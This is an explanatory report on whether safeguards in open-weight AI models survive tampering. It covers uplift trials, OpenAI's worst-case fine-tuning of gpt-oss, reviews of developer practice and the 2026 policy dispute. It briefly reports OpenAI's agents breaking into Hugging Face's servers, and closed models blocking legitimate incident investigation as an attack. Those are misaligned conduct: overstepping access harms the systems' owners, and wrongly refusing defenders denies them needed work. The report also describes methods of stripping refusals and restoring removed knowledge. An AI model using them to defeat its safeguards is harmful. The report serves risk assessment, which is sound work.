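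The internet group is at least as informative about the retraining objection. Its participants could read the public literature for eight weeks in a stocked laboratory, but 93% of them didn't finish. Access to the papers clearly doesn't guarantee the ability to use them. The trial doesn't show that removal would help, though, since nobody received a filtered model.

The trial also can't rule out a substantial benefit from models. Hong and colleagues chose its size expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

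### What mid-2025 models show about later ones

The participants' poor results might have come from a lack of laboratory skill or from bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out which. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing any laboratory work. In the original analysis, only 12 of the 56 people in the model group who had requested the right materials succeeded (21%), which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

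Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), so the laboratory work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". These ordinary mistakes hindered the novices in roughly the way Russinovich's defence is meant to hinder attackers.

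Better models can remove this obstacle even if users' hands-on skills don't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Novices could plausibly benefit more from the 2026 models, but no published laboratory trial seems to have tested this. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

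The trial is still some guide to open models. If the best open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, they reached the level of the models in the trial between late 2025 and mid-2026. A developer releasing a stronger model after that can't rely on the 5.2% figure.

### Who a fixed extra cost deters

If attackers can restore the removed knowledge, removal only makes the model more expensive for them to use. Its value then depends on which attackers can't or won't pay. In an invented example, restoring a model costs $5,000, mostly for skilled work. Curious people won't pay that, half of the determined individuals can't, and organised groups can easily afford it.

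| Attacker | Number | Chance that each causes a serious incident | Expected incidents without the cost | Expected incidents with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curious person | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Determined individual | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Organised group | 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Total | 10,105 | | 0.070 | 0.055 |

The $5,000 cost deters more than 99% of the attackers but prevents only about 21% of the expected incidents, because the groups account for most of them. This result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If a curious person's chance of causing an incident were 1 in 100,000, the expected number of incidents without the cost would be 0.160, and the cost would prevent about 66% of them. As models get better at guiding beginners, the risk may shift toward people whom a modest cost would deter, which would make removal more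 valuable.

The calculation also assumes that every attacker has to retrain the model separately. If one organised group restores the knowledge and posts the model, everyone else only has to download it, and the total goes back to 0.070. The same happens if another developer publishes an equally capable model that still has the knowledge.

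## Deciding whether to publish weights: the gpt-oss case

Before publishing a model, a developer can attack it and measure how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They removed the model's refusals, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with models people could already use. OpenAI published the weights that August, partly because of the results.

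### An attacker with a million-dollar budget

The simulated attacker has technical skill, good training software, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing time, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The fine-tuning attacks on filtered models in the previous sections used less than $100 of computing time.

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to predict a given text. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, and afterward it refused almost none of them. They report that this kind of training can leave a model's general abilities intact.

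For biology, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked on a problem. The training data included biology questions, as well as laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, then tested it on harder puzzles and on simulated computer networks.

They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

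### Small gains over existing models

The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
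| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

OpenAI ran four further tests with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. The model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It did better than the expert baseline on long answers but worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, although part of its training had targeted that skill.

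The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model's score on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Many of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a browser. Even if knowledge had been removed from gpt-oss's weights, an attacker could still have trained the model to stop refusing and given it a browser to look up much of what it lacked.

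OpenAI tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology by cutting several biology datasets to about half their size before training. It did not do this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, yet the two models scored about the same on biology once OpenAI had trained both not to refuse, so halving the data achieved little. This doesn't contradict the stronger results from filtering, because a fact that appeared in 100 documents would still appear in about 50 after such a cut. OpenAI also filtered out hazardous text, but the comparison with o4-mini does not isolate that filter's effect.

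Wallace and colleagues gave hostile training only to gpt-oss, so their comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Their estimate of the model's absolute danger, however, may be too low. They concede that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by continuing to train the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models this way.

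### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the methods before the release. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) lists 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, but METR's table shows eight. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data that resembled the test on protocols. It also reran that test using a corrected version, because the earlier version had overestimated performance.

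METR's main remaining criticism concerns the threshold for "High" risk. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without the threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far below it gpt-oss was. Much of the reassurance about gpt-oss comes from its scoring below o3, but o3, which had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, was itself close to the threshold.

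The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask what would happen if a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model extensively and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

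### How this differs from a claim of removal

A claim of removal compares an unlearned model U with a never-taught model N after the same attack. Wallace and colleagues needed neither. For a model M, they estimated S(a(M)), the score after a strong attack, and used it in two comparisons:

absolute risk: S(a(M)) against a danger threshold T

marginal risk: S(a(M)) − max over i of S(M_i)

where the M_i are the open models that people can already download.

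A model can do well on a test of knowledge removal and badly on OpenAI's two comparisons, or the reverse. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the best existing open model scores 42%. A weak model with no safeguards that scores 40% after an attack would pass both comparisons, although its developer had removed nothing. A much stronger model might have had all its hazardous knowledge removed and still be too dangerous to publish, because it reasons well enough about what it reads to score 70% with a browser and some fine-tuning.

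OpenAI's approach has the advantage of covering help from any source, including skills and web searches. But as with any set of attacks, its result is only a lower bound, and better tools can make it out of date.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out another weakness of marginal risk. If each new open model scores three points higher than the previous best, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the best score has risen by 30 points. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. The abstract of the conference version, published under the same title (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), still makes a marginal claim, concluding that the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

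### Few other developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, one per developer, to see which safeguards for open weights the developers mentioned. They also list 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups. The table combines the two.

| Safeguard | Developers who mention it | Unsolved problems | One of the problems |
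| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing safer training data | 6 of 10 | 3 | Whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 | 3 | How to stop a model from using hazardous documents it retrieves |
| Tests under tampering | 1 of 10 | 4 | Which attacks an evaluator can safely skip |
| Release in stages | 0 of 10 | 3 | Whether attackers can reconstruct parts of a model kept on a server |
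| Tracing copies after release | 0 of 10 | 3 | How to make a watermark survive fine-tuning and merging |

Only OpenAI reported tests under tampering. Casper and colleagues note that some of the other developers may have used safeguards without writing about them. Some of the six that mention training data give it only a sentence or so. Casper and colleagues also think private companies have little incentive to work on these problems, since any safeguard they build will fail against a large enough attack.

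Later reviews found little improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records no tamper-resistant safeguards in open models from Meta and xAI, or in the Chinese models GLM-4.6 and Qwen3. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open models and checked 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

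In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day K3 had overtaken Anthropic's best model on a well-known ranking for one kind of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot does not seem to have published any test of a maliciously fine-tuned K3, or any account of filtering hazardous biology out of its training data.

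### Whether only changes to the weights can persist

The case for unlearning and tamper-resistant training is often made by elimination. Once people can run a model themselves, the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply. Refusal training stays in the weights, but attackers can easily undo it. That seems to leave only unlearning and tamper-resistant training, so a developer who wants protection to last after release should invest in those.

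Good evidence supports the claims about filters and refusals. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, said in an interview that her team had tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Those safeguards make a model refuse, so her finding is little evidence of how hard it would be to restore knowledge that a developer had removed. CBS News reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual label for models whose refusals someone has removed.

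Some users can still be monitored after the weights are published. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rely on companies that run open models in the cloud, which CTC Sentinel (2026) describes as a common arrangement. Those companies could keep logs and filter requests. This may catch a curious beginner, but an attacker who can rent enough machines to run the model himself avoids it.

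The conclusion is less certain than the premises, because refusal training and unlearning are both stored in the weights and last only until someone changes them. A safeguard in the weights can persist, but whether it does depends on how well it withstands attack, and so far unlearning has mostly failed that test too. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI agents are reducing the expertise an attacker needs, because they can do the engineering work. If so, the number of fine-tuning steps an attack takes will become a poorer measure of its difficulty.

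The elimination also leaves out data filtering, whose effect travels with the weights too and has so far withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning has.

A developer can also use safeguards that don't have to be built into the weights. It can publish a weaker model and keep its strongest one private, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss, which scored below o3 on nearly every test. It can also give access in stages, starting with a small group, and stop if that group finds something alarming. Casper and colleagues discuss intermediate forms of release, such as keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server, tying the model to particular hardware or encrypting it, all of which have serious drawbacks. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and current encryption methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than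 gpt-oss-120b. Users also lose the freedom to run the whole model on their own, so Casper and colleagues treat these methods as steps before a full release.

### Controls on materials

Some protection doesn't depend on the model. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, whether the customer used a closed model, an abliterated one or a textbook. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra describes a strategy with four layers that reinforce one another: this screening, restricting access to information, detecting misuse early, and being able to respond to an attack and identify who carried it out.

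A weak safeguard can still be useful as one layer among several. Suppose, for illustration, that tamper resistance stops 30% of attackers and DNA screening stops 60%. If the two work independently, together they stop

1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72

or 72%. In practice they may not be independent, since a group able to retrain a model is probably also better than average at getting around screening. The combined figure would then be lower. Guerra similarly expects model safeguards to stop some lone actors but not a state with a weapons programme, which she thinks early detection and attribution might deter.

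DNA screening works only if suppliers carry it out, and it can't stop an attack that requires no DNA order. It has no counterpart in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only a computer and a connection. A developer can therefore rely on physical controls to make up for weak safeguards against some biological risks, but not against hacking.

### The dispute of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. On July 24, a group including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports 32 initial signatories, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 by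 August 2, including OpenAI.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control published weights and modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that open models increase competition, let organisations keep control of their own data, and let many outsiders find flaws and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

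A recent incident supported the point about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate using leading closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The staff used an open Chinese model instead.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights. But he doubts that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears they help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He wants developers to settle these questions by testing models before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company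 has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) lists the three measures he supports: keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their arguments can still be checked against the evidence from knowledge removal. The signatories are right that openness helps people find flaws, as outside researchers needed the weights to show that RMU and TAR fail. Amodei also has reason for doubt, because finding a flaw doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded, and several years of open research have not produced an unlearning method that withstands determined fine-tuning.

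Removing dangerous knowledge is a more plausible compromise for biology than for cybersecurity, if a developer can make the removal last. Hardly any of the benefits in the letter require a model to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer could remove that knowledge and keep nearly all of them. In cybersecurity, the knowledge that helps an attacker break in also helps a defender investigate, as it did at Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem.

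Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, shares Amodei's doubt that open models favour defenders. In the same article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

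Mandatory testing would require governments to cover open models as well as closed ones. The US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). Only a test before publication can prevent a release, though a later test can still inform people about a danger.

### What a delay buys

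A developer who isn't satisfied with a model's safeguards can wait. If it delays release by d months, and another developer would publish an equally capable model with the same knowledge after t months, the delay keeps that capability from attackers for

min(d, t) months

If a competitor's open model is three months behind, delaying a release by a year gains only three months. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on the developer's lead over other open models.

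Kimi K3 had such a lead in at least one area, hacking. NIST, the US government's standards agency, tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, reached step 11. If Moonshot had withheld K3, attackers who wanted an open model would have had to use something like GLM-5.2 until another developer caught up.

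The lead of closed models over open ones gives governments and companies warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Casper and colleagues cite a lead of 6 to 12 months, while *The Open-Weight Problem*, a 2026 explainer, gives an average of roughly three months and says the gap is narrowing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the lead at about 15% in performance, which can't be converted directly into time.

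The lead also varies by skill. K3 briefly topped a programming ranking, but on NIST's simulated network it reached step 17, while the best US models at hacking reached step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that on another test, which involved exploiting flaws in a browser component to run code, K3 succeeded in none of 41 tasks, while the leading closed models averaged 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the practical gap may be smaller for an attacker who faces those safeguards.

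A few months of warning help more with some risks than with others. If a closed model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, its developer can tell the software's makers, and three months may be enough to distribute a fix before an open model can find the same flaw. In biology, Amodei says defence against a new pathogen would take several years in the best case. Even 12 months of warning, the longest of these estimates, would run out well before such a defence was ready.

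That time may have run out between October 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI was treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" risk in biology by July 2025, and open models would have reached a similar level in that period if they were 3 to 12 months behind. This is only an extrapolation, since the lag in biology may differ from the average, but Guerra's team did find that the open models it tested were "quite comparable" in capability to the leading closed ones.
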